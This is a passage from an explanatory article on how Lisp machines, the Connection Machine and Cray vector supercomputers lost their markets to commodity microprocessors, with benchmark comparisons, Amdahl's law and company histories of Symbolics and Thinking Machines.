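# Specialized computers overtaken by commodity general-purpose microprocessors

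## What were the specialized computers, and what were they up against?

A specialized computer is a machine whose hardware runs one language, algorithm or class of problem faster than an ordinary machine could. Three kinds became well known in the 1980s. Lisp machines ran Lisp, a programming language that artificial intelligence researchers favored. The Connection Machine applied as many as 65,536 very simple processors to one problem. Vector supercomputers, above all those of Cray Research, did arithmetic on whole rows of numbers for weather researchers, weapons laboratories and engineers. By the late 1990s all three had lost most of their market to machines built from commodity microprocessors, which are general-purpose processors on a single chip, sold in large numbers to many kinds of buyers.

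When the specialized machines came out, they were usually faster at their intended tasks than the general-purpose machines on sale. They lost to products that started slower but cost much less and improved quickly. Since about 2005, chip buyers have moved partway back toward specialized hardware. People now also use this history as an analogy for AI, where models trained for one field compete with general ones.

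### What a processor does, and how to fit it to a task

A processor repeats a short cycle. It fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, reads the numbers involved, does the operation and stores the result, all in time with a clock. The computer architects Hennessy and Patterson (2019), in *A New Golden Age for Computer Architecture*, give the running time of a program as a product of three terms:

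time per program = instructions per program × clock cycles per instruction × time per clock cycle

Most programs are scalar code, which handles one number at a time. To add two columns of 64 numbers, a scalar processor repeats a loop 64 times, and each pass also needs instructions to load the numbers, keep count and decide whether to repeat. A vector instruction operates on the whole column, so the processor fetches a handful of instructions instead of several hundred. The numbers also sit in memory in a regular pattern, so the memory can deliver them in a steady stream. Programmers call code that can run this way vector code. If each step of a calculation needs the result of the step before, the calculation stays scalar and vector hardware doesn't speed it up.

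Another option is to add more arithmetic units and run them in parallel. The cheapest way to control them is SIMD (single instruction, multiple data), in which a single stream of instructions makes many processors carry out the same operation at once on different data. This makes the machine less flexible. When a program treats negative numbers one way and positive numbers another, some processors must wait while the others work. A computer that puts hundreds or thousands of processors on one problem is called massively parallel, whether or not it uses SIMD.

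Supplying a processor with data is often harder than doing the arithmetic. According to Hennessy and Patterson, reading from a 32-kilobyte cache, a small fast memory close to the processor, takes about 200 times as much energy as adding two 32-bit integers. General-purpose chips devote a lot of space to cache because most programs reuse recent data in ways that nobody can predict exactly. A designer who knows the pattern in advance can instead spend money on memory bandwidth, the amount of data that memory delivers per second.

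Special instructions can do in one step what an ordinary processor does in several. Lisp machines, for example, had them for checking a value's data type. Lower precision also helps in tasks that tolerate it, as neural networks usually do, because circuits for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers are smaller than circuits for 64-bit ones and more of them fit on a chip. Cray's scientific customers wanted high precision, and his machines worked in 64 bits.

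These choices compete for the same silicon, so a chip cannot have all of them. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018) compares an Intel server processor with an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), a type of chip first developed for drawing images. The Intel chip does 28 calculations in parallel. The Nvidia chip does 3,584 and has nearly ten times the memory bandwidth, but its clock runs at less than half the speed, and data from its nearest cache takes 80 clock cycles to arrive, against 5 to 12 on the Intel chip. The GPU is therefore much faster on long, regular calculations but slower on ordinary programs full of decisions.

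### A matter of degree

A specialized computer may still be able to run other programs. The most specialized chips have a single fixed function. Hennessy and Patterson place a broad middle group between those and general-purpose processors. Chips in this group suit one class of applications but remain programmable, and they can often run any program given enough time and memory. GPUs belong to this group. Engineers also call such a chip an accelerator because it usually works beside a general-purpose processor and takes over one family of calculations.

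Lisp machines and Crays were among the more general of these computers, and could compute anything that an ordinary computer could. Symbolics, the best-known maker of Lisp machines, even sold a kit for programming its computers in Pascal, a language quite different from Lisp. These machines were specialized because their extra circuits raised the price of every unit, but only buyers with one kind of work benefited much. The first Connection Machine, the CM-1, was narrower. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* lists stock trading, artificial intelligence and fluid dynamics among its applications, but also describes it as "useful only for certain problems."

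Specialized computers competed with microprocessors mostly on speed and price. A buyer who switched to an ordinary computer could nearly always still do the job, though less conveniently and, at first, much more slowly.

### Amdahl's law

Hardware that speeds up only part of a program runs into a limit, which carries the name of Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM. Let *s* be the fraction of the running time that stays at the old speed, and let the rest run *N* times faster. Then

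speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

A program that runs for 100 seconds on one processor might spend 10 of them on strictly sequential work. Spreading the other 90 seconds of work over 64 processors cuts that part to 1.4 seconds, so the whole program takes 11.4 seconds and runs only 8.8 times faster. With 65,536 processors, it would still take slightly more than 10 seconds.

Amdahl based his 1967 argument in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities* on the programs of the day, and the formula came later. About 40% of the instructions those programs executed were for managing data, and this work appeared sequential. He thought a dedicated special-purpose system might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size, which limited the gain from parallel hardware to five to seven times. He concluded that effort to increase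 parallel speed was wasted unless sequential speed rose by nearly as much. This was a problem for sellers of specialized hardware, because a fast vector unit or a large array of processors still needed a good scalar processor.

Amdahl's law assumes a problem of fixed size, so it most limits people who want the same job done sooner. Scientists who get a machine with a thousand processors tend to run a bigger simulation instead. The sequential part often grows much less than the rest, so speed-ups on massively parallel machines can far exceed the law's limit.

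### Moore's law, Dennard scaling and fixed cost

Moore's law is the forecast that the number of components on a chip, mostly transistors, will double at a steady interval. *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits* (Moore, 1965) put the interval at one year, and Moore lengthened it to two years in 1975, according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. The forecast was about cost from the beginning, because Moore tracked the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest.

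Dennard scaling kept the extra transistors from overheating the chip. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) showed that if engineers halve a transistor's dimensions and voltage, and adjust its chemistry to match, the circuit runs twice as fast on a quarter of the power. It also takes up a quarter of the area, so the heat per square millimeter stays the same. The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) explains that without this scaling, each added transistor would bring more heat until the device melted.

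Any computer maker could take advantage of both trends. A maker of Lisp machines could use smaller transistors, but only by paying for a new design. Designing a chip and preparing its production is a fixed cost, which stays the same however many chips the company sells, unlike the variable cost of making each additional chip. Moore had already noted in his article that a manufacturer could spread the cost of engineering over many identical items. Thompson and Spanuth put the fixed cost of a specialized chip on the most advanced technology of 2018 at about $80 million, which is $8 per chip over 10 million chips but $8,000 per chip over 10,000. Designs cost far less in the 1980s, but makers of specialized computers always had few units over which to spread the cost.

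### From a calculator chip to the workstation

Intel's work on the general-purpose microprocessor began in April 1969, when it agreed to make calculator chips for the Japanese firm Busicom. Intel was then a memory company less than a year old. In Thompson and Spanuth's account, Busicom wanted a chip designed only for calculators, but Intel chose to build a general-purpose one.

According to *History of 4004*, an account by the engineers Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, Busicom proposed a set of seven chips. Intel's *Announcing a New Era of Integrated Electronics* counts twelve. The set was already partly programmable, since Busicom meant to use the same chips in several calculators, billing machines and cash registers. Marcian Hoff, Intel's liaison with Busicom, worried that the design was too complicated and its packaging too expensive. To save money, he suggested simpler, more general hardware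 that left more of the work to software, with a processor that would fetch a calculator program from memory. Busicom's managers looked at both designs in October 1969 and picked Intel's.

Intel had fully working samples of the 4004 processor by March 1971. The chip had about 2,300 transistors, handled four bits at a time and ran roughly 100,000 instructions per second. Busicom held exclusive rights to it but was in financial trouble and needed lower prices. In May 1971 Intel got back the right to sell the chips for anything except desktop calculators. According to Intel, it paid $60,000, the sum Busicom had invested in development. Intel announced the 4004 publicly in November. The designers expected to sell it mainly for controlling other equipment, and two of them worried that customers used to minicomputers would not accept anything so slow.

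Large volume came with the personal computer, partly by luck. Intel's ambitious project of the late 1970s, the iAPX-432, built object-oriented programming into the hardware and had an operating system written in the new language Ada. It ran years late, so Intel had a second team produce a stopgap, the 8086, within a year. The 432 performed badly, and Intel dropped it in 1986. IBM chose a version of the 8086 for its 1981 PC, which it hoped would sell 250,000 machines by 1986. Hennessy and Patterson put worldwide sales at 100 million.

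The microprocessors that first worried the makers of specialized computers came from a different line, called RISC, or reduced instruction set computers. A RISC processor has few, simple instructions, which designers can make run very fast. Small groups at Berkeley and Stanford built early examples in 1982 and 1983. Engineers at the computer maker DEC later found that a processor with complex instructions executed about 75% as many instructions per program as a RISC processor, but took five to six times as many clock cycles for each. At the same clock speed, the RISC processor was therefore about four times faster.

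Sun and other companies put these chips into workstations, single-user computers for engineers and scientists that usually ran the Unix operating system. RISC workstations sold in smaller numbers than PCs but far larger numbers than supercomputers, and their owners did not have to share them. In ADMIN's *A Brief History of Supercomputers*, a former graduate student recalls having a university's vector machines almost to himself, losing nearly all of that time once other people discovered them, and being thankful for Sun workstations.

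### The machines

The prices below are of different kinds. The Cray-1 figure is what the US National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) paid as Cray Research's first official customer, according to NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3*. Ingenium, a group of Canadian museums, dates the Symbolics 3600 series to 1983, but the two prices are for later models in the series. One comes from a Symbolics press release at the Computer History Museum and the other from the Centre for Computing History's *Symbolics 3620*. The year of Symbolics' bankruptcy comes from the Computer History Wiki's *Symbolics*.

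| Machine | Maker | Year | Purpose | Price | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cray-1 | Cray Research | 1976 | Vector arithmetic for scientific simulation | $8.86 million with disks (1977) | Faster vector models replaced it |
| Symbolics 3600 series | Symbolics | 1983 | Writing and running large Lisp programs | $65,900 (model 3650); $49,900 (model 3620) | Maker bankrupt in 1996 |
| Connection Machine CM-1 | Thinking Machines, founded 1982 | Mid-1980s | SIMD work on many data items at once | — | Maker's last model used Sun's SuperSPARC microprocessors; bankrupt in 1994 |
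| Cray T932 | Cray Research | 1995 | Vector arithmetic, with 32 processors | $35 million | Workstation maker SGI bought Cray Research in 1996 |

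## Why did ordinary workstations replace Lisp machines?

In the 1970s most serious Lisp programs ran on the PDP-10, a large DEC computer that many people used at once. Around 1980, fifteen researchers at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory shared one computer with a 1 MHz processor and 2 megabytes of main memory, according to *Rebuttal to Stallman's Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI* by Dan Weinreb, who had worked at the laboratory and helped found Symbolics.

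Time-sharing works well when most users are idle most of the time, but Lisp users kept the machine busy because their programs were large and highly interactive. As Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues explained in *LISP Machine Progress Report* (1977), the shared PDP-10 spent much of its time moving pieces of programs between disk and memory. Its 18-bit addresses also limited a program to 262,144 words of memory. Some Lisp programs already had difficulty fitting, and the group expected future ones to need five or ten times as much.

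Lisp programs required extra work from the computer as they ran. A Lisp variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, so the running program must check the type of each value before using it. A Fortran compiler can determine in advance which variables hold integers and pick the matching instructions. Lisp programmers also create lists and other objects without explicitly freeing the memory, so the system has to find the objects that the program can no longer reach and reuse their space, a process called garbage collection.

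The MIT group solved this by giving each user a whole computer, with 24-bit addresses and a type field in every word. They expected each machine to cost about $80,000 if a company produced it. Its processor was fairly ordinary. The group called it "very unspecialized" and put most of the Lisp support into microcode, the small programs inside a processor that carry out its instructions. They thought this made the processor faster, cheaper and easier to debug.

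Sharing a computer and having too few memory addresses were problems that any single-user machine with long enough addresses would solve, whatever language it ran. Nobody sold a suitable one in 1977, but by the mid-1980s several workstation companies did. After that, only faster type checking, function calls and garbage collection, along with better software, could justify the price of a Lisp machine.

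### The companies

Two companies came out of the MIT laboratory. Richard Greenblatt, one of the designers, wanted to run a company without outside investors. Most of his colleagues thought this unrealistic and founded Symbolics in 1980, while Greenblatt founded Lisp Machines, Inc. (LMI). Texas Instruments later entered the market with the Explorer, and Xerox sold Lisp machines that grew out of its own research on personal computing. *Matching hardware to Lisp yields peak performance* (1986), an article on the Explorer, lists much the same requirements as the MIT group had: type tags, support for garbage collection and a large address space.

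Symbolics started with the LM-2, a repackaged MIT machine, in 1981. Its own design, the 3600, came out in 1983, a year later than planned, according to the Centre for Computing History. With the 3600, Symbolics gave up the MIT group's unspecialized processor and built much more of the Lisp support into hardware.

### How the 3600 ran Lisp

*Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) explains how the 3600 used the 36 bits in each word of memory. In a word that held an integer, 32 bits stored the number and a 2-bit tag recorded its type. A word that pointed to an object had a 6-bit tag and a 28-bit address, enough to address about a gigabyte.

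The remaining 2 bits made lists more compact. A Lisp list normally takes two words per element, one for the element and one for the address of the rest of the list. If the elements were stored next to each other in memory, the 2 bits could indicate this, and the list needed only half the space. The 4 extra bits per word added about 10% to the memory and 11% to the disk space that a system needed.

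Most instructions worked on a stack, where a program adds and removes values at the top. An Add instruction could take its inputs from the stack and leave the sum there, so it didn't have to name three locations. Instructions were therefore only 17 bits long, and two fitted into a word. The processor kept the top of the stack, up to 1,024 words, in its own fast memory. A function's arguments were usually already there, and a simple call and return took fewer than 20 clock cycles. Fast calls mattered because Lisp programs tend to consist of many small functions that call each other constantly.

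The tags also helped with garbage collection. A collector follows addresses from object to object to find what the program can still reach. On an ordinary computer an address and an integer can look the same, but on the 3600 the tag distinguished them. Symbolics' collector concentrated on recently created objects, most of which soon fall out of use. The hardware helped track references to these objects, so the collector didn't have to search all of memory every time.

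### One addition, on two kinds of hardware

When a Lisp program adds *a* and *b*, their types may be unknown at compile time. They could be small integers or floating-point numbers, or one could be a list because of a programming error.

The 3600 added two numbers and checked their types with a single Add instruction. In one clock cycle of about 200 nanoseconds, the processor fetched both values, added them as if they were integers, checked for overflow and examined both tags. It also decoded the next instruction. If both tags indicated small integers and the sum fitted, the processor kept the result. If not, it switched to microcode that converted the numbers, added them in some other way or reported an error. The check took no extra time in the most common case.

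An ordinary processor has to do these checks one after another. Steenkiste and Hennessy's 1986 paper *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* measured the time this takes on MIPS-X, a RISC processor that Stanford was developing. Adding two numbers took 1 cycle without checks but 59 cycles with type and overflow checks. At the planned speed of 50 nanoseconds per cycle, the checked addition would take about 3 microseconds, roughly 15 times as long as on the 3600.

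Most of those 59 cycles went into a general-purpose routine that could handle every kind of number. Steenkiste and Hennessy suggested testing for integers first and calling the routine only when the test failed. Lucid, a company that sold Lisp for ordinary computers, had an especially efficient way to represent integers. Zubkoff (1990), in *Unaligned Data Trapping*, explains that Lucid kept the tag in the lowest 3 bits of a 32-bit word and reserved two tags for even and odd integers. In effect, the computer stored each integer as four times its value, so 5 became 20 and 7 became 28. Adding these with an ordinary add instruction gave 48, which already represented 12, so the program didn't have to remove or restore any tags.

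Checking the types is also easy because the last two bits of every such integer are zero. The program can combine the two words with a logical OR, test the last two bits of the result, and branch to the slow routine if either is set. With the addition and an overflow check, this takes about five instructions. On a processor with a 50-nanosecond cycle, they would take 250 nanoseconds if nothing stalled, which is close to the 3600's time.

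Lucid did some other type checks with almost no extra computation. Many processors stop with an error, or trap, when a program reads a full word from an address that is not a multiple of four. A compiler can subtract the expected tag from the address as part of the read instruction. If the tag is right, the resulting address is a multiple of four and the read succeeds, but with most wrong tags the processor traps. Sun's SPARC processor also had special add instructions that treated the lowest two bits of each word as a tag.

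### How much was the hardware worth?

Steenkiste and Hennessy ran eleven Lisp programs on a simulator of MIPS-X. About 22% of the running time went to handling tags, and about 25% to function calls and returns. Individual programs varied widely. One that worked on data structures spent 38% of its time on array operations with type and bounds checks on, but only 3% with them off. Turning off the checks in integer arithmetic made a program like Tak, a small test made up mostly of function calls, 6.3 times faster.

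For a typical program, though, Amdahl's law puts a fairly low limit on the speedup from tag hardware. If tag handling takes 22% of the running time and special hardware eliminates it, the program runs 1/0.78, or about 1.3, times as fast. The Lisp system in the study did not check types in list operations, and adding those checks lengthened the running time by 14.6%. Hardware that eliminated this extra time as well would make a fully checked program run about 1.5 times as fast. In 1987 the same two researchers found that minimal hardware support gave most of the benefit, and that handling tags could take fairly little time even without hardware support.

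Compilers were improving too. From 1981 to 1984, Richard Gabriel ran a study at Stanford in which developers of Lisp systems timed the same set of small programs. Gabriel wrote in *Performance and Evaluation of Lisp Systems* that the most common reaction to the results was to go quietly back to the terminal and improve the systems. Over the four years, some systems became two or three times faster overall and up to four times faster on particular tests. The 3600 did well in this period, but raw speed could make up for a lack of Lisp hardware. In 1983 a 3600 ran the Tak benchmark in 0.59 seconds. A Cray-1, which had no hardware designed for Lisp, took 0.048 seconds.

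In January 1987, Moon, a technical director at Symbolics, published a comparison of three machines with similar cycle times: a Symbolics 3640, a DEC VAX and a Motorola 68020 microprocessor at 10 MHz. The 3640 ran Boyer, a theorem-proving program from Gabriel's set, 2.1 times as fast as the 68020, even though the 3640 did full error checking and the 68020 program did not. But Moon had timed the 68020 at 16 MHz and scaled the result down to 10 MHz. At 16 MHz, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast as the 68020.

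The 3640 was one of the slower models in its family, so this understates what Symbolics could offer. But the comparison with the VAX also depended heavily on software, since the 3640 was 1.75 times as fast as the VAX running one Lisp system and 3.9 times as fast as the VAX running another. Moon warned readers not to take the numbers very seriously. He also expected conventional hardware to stay a couple of years ahead in cycle time and in price per cycle, because its makers had a larger market.

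The widest comparison came from NASA's Ames Research Center. For *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*, Ragharan and Galant (1992) ran the same Lisp programs on several machines, with default compiler settings and no type declarations. The table gives processor time in seconds. The IIM45000 was a Lisp machine from Integrated Inference Machines, a small company.

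| Program | Main work | Symbolics 3675 | IIM45000 | Sun-4 | MIPS M/2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyer | Lists and function calls | 25.5 | 6.0 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| Browse | Pattern matching, as in expert systems | 11.7 | 6.8 | 6.1 | 7.6 |
| Traverse | Following pointers through a graph | 39.7 | 16.0 | 31.0 | 24.3 |
| Whetstone | Mixed scientific arithmetic | 17.3 | 14.8 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Linpack | Linear equations | 130 | 80 | 384 | 449 |

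The Sun-4 outperformed the Symbolics on two symbolic programs of the kind people bought Lisp machines to run. It ran Boyer about four times as fast and Browse almost twice as fast. The Symbolics was three times as fast as the Sun on Linpack, which does millions of array and floating-point operations. Without type declarations, an ordinary computer had to check types in software for each operation.

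Ragharan and Galant did not intend the times as a ranking of the hardware, and the machines were of different ages. The Symbolics 3675 dates from 1985, while the first Sun-4 appeared in 1987. The IIM45000, whose maker entered the market only in 1986, roughly matched the Sun on Boyer and Browse and clearly beat it on the other three programs. So Lisp hardware still helped when the processor around it was reasonably new. To keep that advantage, a Lisp machine company had to design new processors about as often as Sun did, with far fewer customers to share the fixed cost.

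Programmers could also make Lisp programs run much faster on ordinary computers. On a DEC 8800, a large conventional machine, the Linpack benchmark took 657 seconds as written. Adding type declarations reduced this to 157 seconds. Giving the program enough memory that it never had to collect garbage reduced it further to 81 seconds, well below the 130 seconds on the Symbolics. The declarations sacrificed some safety and convenience because they let the compiler leave out type checks. On the Boyer benchmark, more memory alone halved the time.

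Customers with other kinds of work had even less reason to buy a Lisp machine. When Ragharan and Galant ran an Ada version of Linpack, the MIPS computer finished in 29 seconds and the Symbolics took 300.

### From growth to decline

By fall 1985, Symbolics had installed more than 1,500 systems and employed over 650 people. In a biography preserved on Knowledge (XXG), a Wikipedia mirror, Russell Noftsker, its chief executive for much of this period, put annual sales at over $100 million by 1986. All makers combined had sold perhaps 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988.

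Symbolics grew steadily through 1986, but its revenue fell and it made losses from 1987 to 1989, according to financial figures Weinreb cites. The Computer History Wiki dates the company's bankruptcy to 1996, while some accounts say 1993. The sales figures are a better guide than the bankruptcy date to when customers turned away, and they point to 1987.

Software companies were leaving Lisp machines around the same time. Call-A.P.P.L.E.'s *Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Macintosh programmers, describes how sellers of development software that cost $60,000 a copy and had run only on $90,000 computers moved it to Unix workstations and powerful PCs. A fast 386 PC and a version of KEE, one of the best-known packages, together cost about $30,000. Several makers of Lisp machines had gone bankrupt in the two years before the article.

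Symbolics lowered its costs by moving from standard parts in the first 3600s to semi-custom chips in a later series, and then to a custom processor, Ivory, in its last machines. In 1988 both Symbolics and Texas Instruments announced boards that put a Lisp processor inside an Apple Macintosh II. Some customers liked this arrangement. Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory had 80 Macintosh IIs for routine work, 15 of them with the Texas Instruments board, as well as 34 Explorers and two Symbolics machines. But a customer with such a board already owned an ordinary computer, so the Lisp processor had to be worth its price as an extra.

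### Why did Symbolics fail?

Weinreb partly blames a shortage of applications. Symbolics did very well selling to programmers who developed software on its machines, but it knew it would only really succeed if other companies wrote applications for the machines and sold them to a much larger group of users. Weinreb says only one company did, ICAD, which made a computer-aided design system.

Users of finished applications had good reasons to prefer ordinary workstations. They often needed a program to work with other software that didn't run on a Symbolics Lisp machine, or wanted to spread the cost of the computer over several uses. Unix made this easier because developers could move software from one maker's workstation to another's. New compilers also ran Lisp on these machines well enough for most purposes, and few software companies wanted to sell a product that ran only on special hardware.

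Moon pointed out that the processor usually made up less than 25% of the cost of a system, and that disks, power supplies and metal cases cost the same whatever language a computer ran. A cheaper processor therefore didn't make the whole computer much cheaper. This argument holds for a buyer who wants a complete system only for Lisp. But for someone who already has a workstation, or needs one for other software, the whole Lisp machine is an extra expense.

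A second explanation is the collapse of the market for expert systems, programs that apply large sets of if-then rules to a specialist's problem. Many customers bought Symbolics machines to build these systems. Some worked well. American Express used an expert system on Symbolics machines to help staff spot fraudulent card use, and *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), quoted by Weinreb, gives an estimated return on the investment of 45–67%. But academics and companies had promised far too much, and Weinreb dates the backlash to about 1988. The US defense research agency DARPA, which had paid for many of the machines indirectly through research grants, also cut its funding in the late 1980s.

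This backlash surely made the decline steeper, and Weinreb says that interest in Lisp fell too far for Symbolics' later products to succeed. But it is less convincing as the main cause, because Symbolics' revenue began to fall in 1987, before the backlash began by Weinreb's dating. By then, companies that still wanted expert systems could run them on cheaper computers, so even if demand had held up, much of it would probably have gone to workstations and PCs.

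Weinreb also describes management problems at Symbolics. Conflicts led much of the top management to resign, and the chief executives who followed didn't understand what was happening to the market. The company had signed long leases on new offices and a factory for growth that never came, and it couldn't sublet them because there was a glut of office space. The software developers in Massachusetts and the hardware engineers in California coordinated poorly. Weinreb also agrees with critics who say that Symbolics spent money extravagantly.

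According to Weinreb, Symbolics also hardly advertised its excellent tools for programming in Fortran, C and Ada. These tools might have widened its market. People inside the company who doubted that Lisp hardware would keep its lead were told that they just didn't get it.

Better managers could have saved Symbolics money and perhaps moved it to commodity processors in time. Noftsker's summary is that commodity chips passed the company's products before it could switch. But bad management at Symbolics doesn't explain why the whole product category disappeared. LMI, Texas Instruments and Xerox had different managers, and the last two were large companies with other sources of income, yet none of them sustained a Lisp machine business. The best explanation is that they all sold expensive computers whose speed advantage was shrinking and which ran little of the software that people wanted to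 use alongside Lisp.

### Was the software the real loss?

Many former users would say speed was never the main attraction. On a Symbolics machine, the operating system, editor, debugger and user's program were all written in Lisp and worked together. A programmer could inspect more than half a million lines of system code and change a program while it was running. The hardware checked types and array bounds as programs ran, so a mistake usually led to a clear error message instead of a wrong answer. Moon argued that the benchmarks were unfair to Symbolics because they used only the basic Lisp features that every system shared, while the more advanced software couldn't run on conventional machines at all.

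Weinreb later worked on an airline reservation system at ITA Software, with what he believed was the largest team of Common Lisp programmers in the world. They used ordinary computers, and he still wished he had a Lisp machine. The programmer Paul Graham disagreed in a comment reproduced on the Lisp blog lemonodor (2007). He found Lucid's Lisp on a Sun as fast as Symbolics' own, but said he switched because the Lisp machines were needlessly complicated.

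In 1987 Moon thought that programmers would have to choose between safety and speed on a conventional processor, unless it was much faster than the Lisp machine's. Processors did become much faster, and Symbolics eventually moved its system, including the programming environment, to DEC's Alpha microprocessor, but Weinreb writes that by then it was "too little, too late."

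## Why did the Connection Machine turn to commodity chips, and why did its maker still fail?

Danny Hillis began designing the Connection Machine around 1980, as a student at the MIT laboratory that had also produced the Lisp machine. A Symbolics 3600, which was a Lisp machine, could serve as the Connection Machine's controlling computer, and the makers of both machines sold first to artificial intelligence researchers. But Hillis had a different complaint about ordinary computers, which was that a single processor handled one piece of data at a time while the rest of memory sat idle.

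Hillis wanted a computer to reason with common-sense knowledge in the form of a semantic network, a web of concepts linked by their relations. He proposed giving each concept its own small processor so that the machine could search the whole web at once.

### One instruction, 65,536 processors

A full-size Connection Machine had 65,536 processors, 16 to a chip. Each worked on one bit at a time and, in the first model, had only 4,096 bits of memory. *Architecture and Applications of the Connection Machine* (Tucker and Robertson, 1988) explains how one program controlled them all. The program ran on an ordinary computer, the front end. When it reached an operation on parallel data, the front end sent the instruction to a sequencer, which broke it into tiny steps and broadcast them to every processor. Each processor also had a one-bit flag and stored its result only if the flag was one, so a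 program could apply an operation to some items and skip others.

The 4,096 chips were wired as a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each chip had a 12-digit binary number, and a wire joined any two chips whose numbers differed in exactly one digit, so each chip had 12 neighbors. A message could travel between any two chips by changing one digit per hop, which took at most 12 hops and six on average. Circuits on the chips, together called the router, picked the path and held messages that had to wait.

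### Adding lists and following links

Suppose a program must add two lists of 65,536 32-bit numbers. Each processor holds one pair. It reads a bit of each number, adds them with the carry from the previous position, stores the result and moves on to the next bit. On the first model each bit took 0.75 microseconds, so the whole addition took about 24 microseconds. That is slow for one sum, but all 65,536 finish together. An ordinary computer that did one addition per microsecond would take about 2,700 times as long to add the lists.

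With lists of ten numbers, the ordinary computer would finish in 10 microseconds. The Connection Machine would still take 24, and nearly all its processors would be idle.

Now suppose that each item links to another item chosen at random, and the program must send every number along its link. The second model, the CM-2, took 96 microseconds to send 32-bit numbers to neighbors in a regular grid, but typically took about 600 to send them along scattered links, because the messages traveled farther and collided. If the ordinary computer can also follow one link per microsecond, the Connection Machine's advantage shrinks to about 110 times. Thinking Machines' *Connection Machine Model CM-2 Technical Summary* (1987) lists 2.5 billion additions per second but only 80 to 250 million scattered memory accesses. This was a weakness in a computer meant to search webs of links, although a hundredfold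 gain was still useful.

Tucker and Robertson, who both worked for the company, report a gain of about that size on a real problem, arranging the parts of a chip to keep the wires short. For 15,000 parts, this could take 100 to 360 hours on an unnamed conventional computer and less than two hours on a full Connection Machine.

Programmers also learned to reorganize calculations that look sequential. To get the running totals of a list of 65,536 numbers, one per processor, each processor adds the number one place to its left, then the partial total two places to its left, then four, and so on. After 16 rounds, every processor holds the total up to its own position, while a sequential program needs 65,535 additions. *Thinking Machines Corporation*, a history by MIT students based largely on interviews with former staff, ranks these "parallel prefix" operations as the most important of the basic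 techniques the company's programmers developed.

### The CM-1

Hillis founded Thinking Machines in May 1983 with his teacher Marvin Minsky and Sheryl Handler, a planning consultant who had helped start a genetics company. Handler became president. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) reports that they raised $16 million from private investors. In 1984 DARPA added a contract worth about $4.5 million. Gilliam's history of DARPA's parallel computing projects gives the terms as $3 million for a 16,384-processor prototype and a $1.65 million option to extend it to full size.

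Published accounts disagree about the dates, partly because the company showed its machines well before it sold them. Tucker and Robertson date the prototype's first demonstration to May 1985 and the full-size machine's to that November, but the CM-1 did not go on sale until April 1986. The CM-2 followed in April 1987, the date on its manual, although Taubes and Gilliam both put it a year earlier. Thinking Machines' *The Connection Machine CM-5 Technical Summary* is dated October 1991, while the MIT students give November for the CM-5. The Computer History Museum dates the company's founding to 1982 on one page and 1983 on another, and Tucker and Robertson support 1983.

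| Model | Introduced | Processors | Control | Intended buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CM-1 | April 1986 | Up to 65,536 one-bit processors | SIMD | AI researchers |
| CM-2 | April 1987 | The same number, with up to 2,048 floating-point chips | SIMD | Scientists and oil companies |
| CM-5 | October 1991 | 32 to 16,384 SPARC microprocessors, with optional vector units | Each processor runs its own instructions | Scientists and large data centers |

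The CM-1 sold badly. Taubes and the Computer History Museum's *Thinking Machines Corporation (TMC)* both put total sales at seven, while Gilliam puts them at about twelve by 1987. Few AI laboratories could pay $5 million for a computer, and DARPA arranged and subsidized most of the sales.

Even AI researchers who got a Connection Machine often found it hard to use. Each processor had only 4,096 bits of memory, enough for about 500 characters of text, which left little room for a document or a complicated concept. Gerard Salton, a text-search expert at Cornell, reported "horrible" results. All files had to pass through the front end, which made reading and writing them very slow. The machine also lacked hardware for floating-point arithmetic, which scientists use for fractions and very large numbers, and it couldn't run Fortran, the language scientists usually used.

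Hillis had expected faster progress in AI. He later told the MIT students that he had been "personally naive about how difficult common sense reasoning was." More processors helped little when nobody knew what program to run on them. The company needed customers who already had enormous calculations to run, such as scientists.

### Floating-point chips for the CM-2

The CM-2 had sixteen times as much memory, a fast disk system and a version of Fortran. It kept the one-bit processors but offered a floating-point chip for every 32 of them. In one step, 32 processors supplied one bit from each of 32 different numbers, but the floating-point chip needed all the bits of one number together. Engineers put another custom chip between the processors and the floating-point chip to assemble the bits into complete numbers. With this hardware, floating-point calculations ran more than 20 times faster.

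Dave Waltz, who ran the company's AI group, told Taubes that many of the CM-2's first customers did most of their computing on its 2,048 floating-point chips and ignored its 65,536 one-bit processors. For a later version, the CM-200, the company rewrote nearly all the system software to "get the bit processors out of the way," as the MIT students put it, and programs then ran three to five times faster.

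Thinking Machines could have dropped the one-bit processors sooner. In 1986 it sent DARPA a proposal for a CM-2 with off-the-shelf microprocessors. Hillis favored a 32-bit design, but Brewster Kahle, one of the CM-1's architects, successfully argued for keeping the one-bit processors because they were small, simple and used memory efficiently.

The CM-2 still made the company the market leader in parallel supercomputers. In 1989 the company had revenue of $45 million and its first profit, $700,000. Revenue rose to about $65 million in 1990.

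### Bell's verdict on SIMD

Gordon Bell, who had designed the VAX computers at DEC, considered SIMD hardware a dead end by 1992. In *Ultracomputers* he wrote that it was "only suitable for a few, very large-scale problems" and uneconomical for a normal mix of work. A SIMD machine could run only one very large parallel job at a time and was nearly useless for scalar code, whereas some 200 people might be working at once on a shared supercomputer.

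Bell slightly overstated the first point, since operators could split a CM-2 into up to four sections, each with its own front end. Tucker and Robertson also list applications in nine fields, from geophysics to matching protein sequences, and conclude that the machine was general-purpose. But each of these applications needed a lot of data to keep the processors busy. A computing center could find users in many fields and still not have enough suitable work to justify the price.

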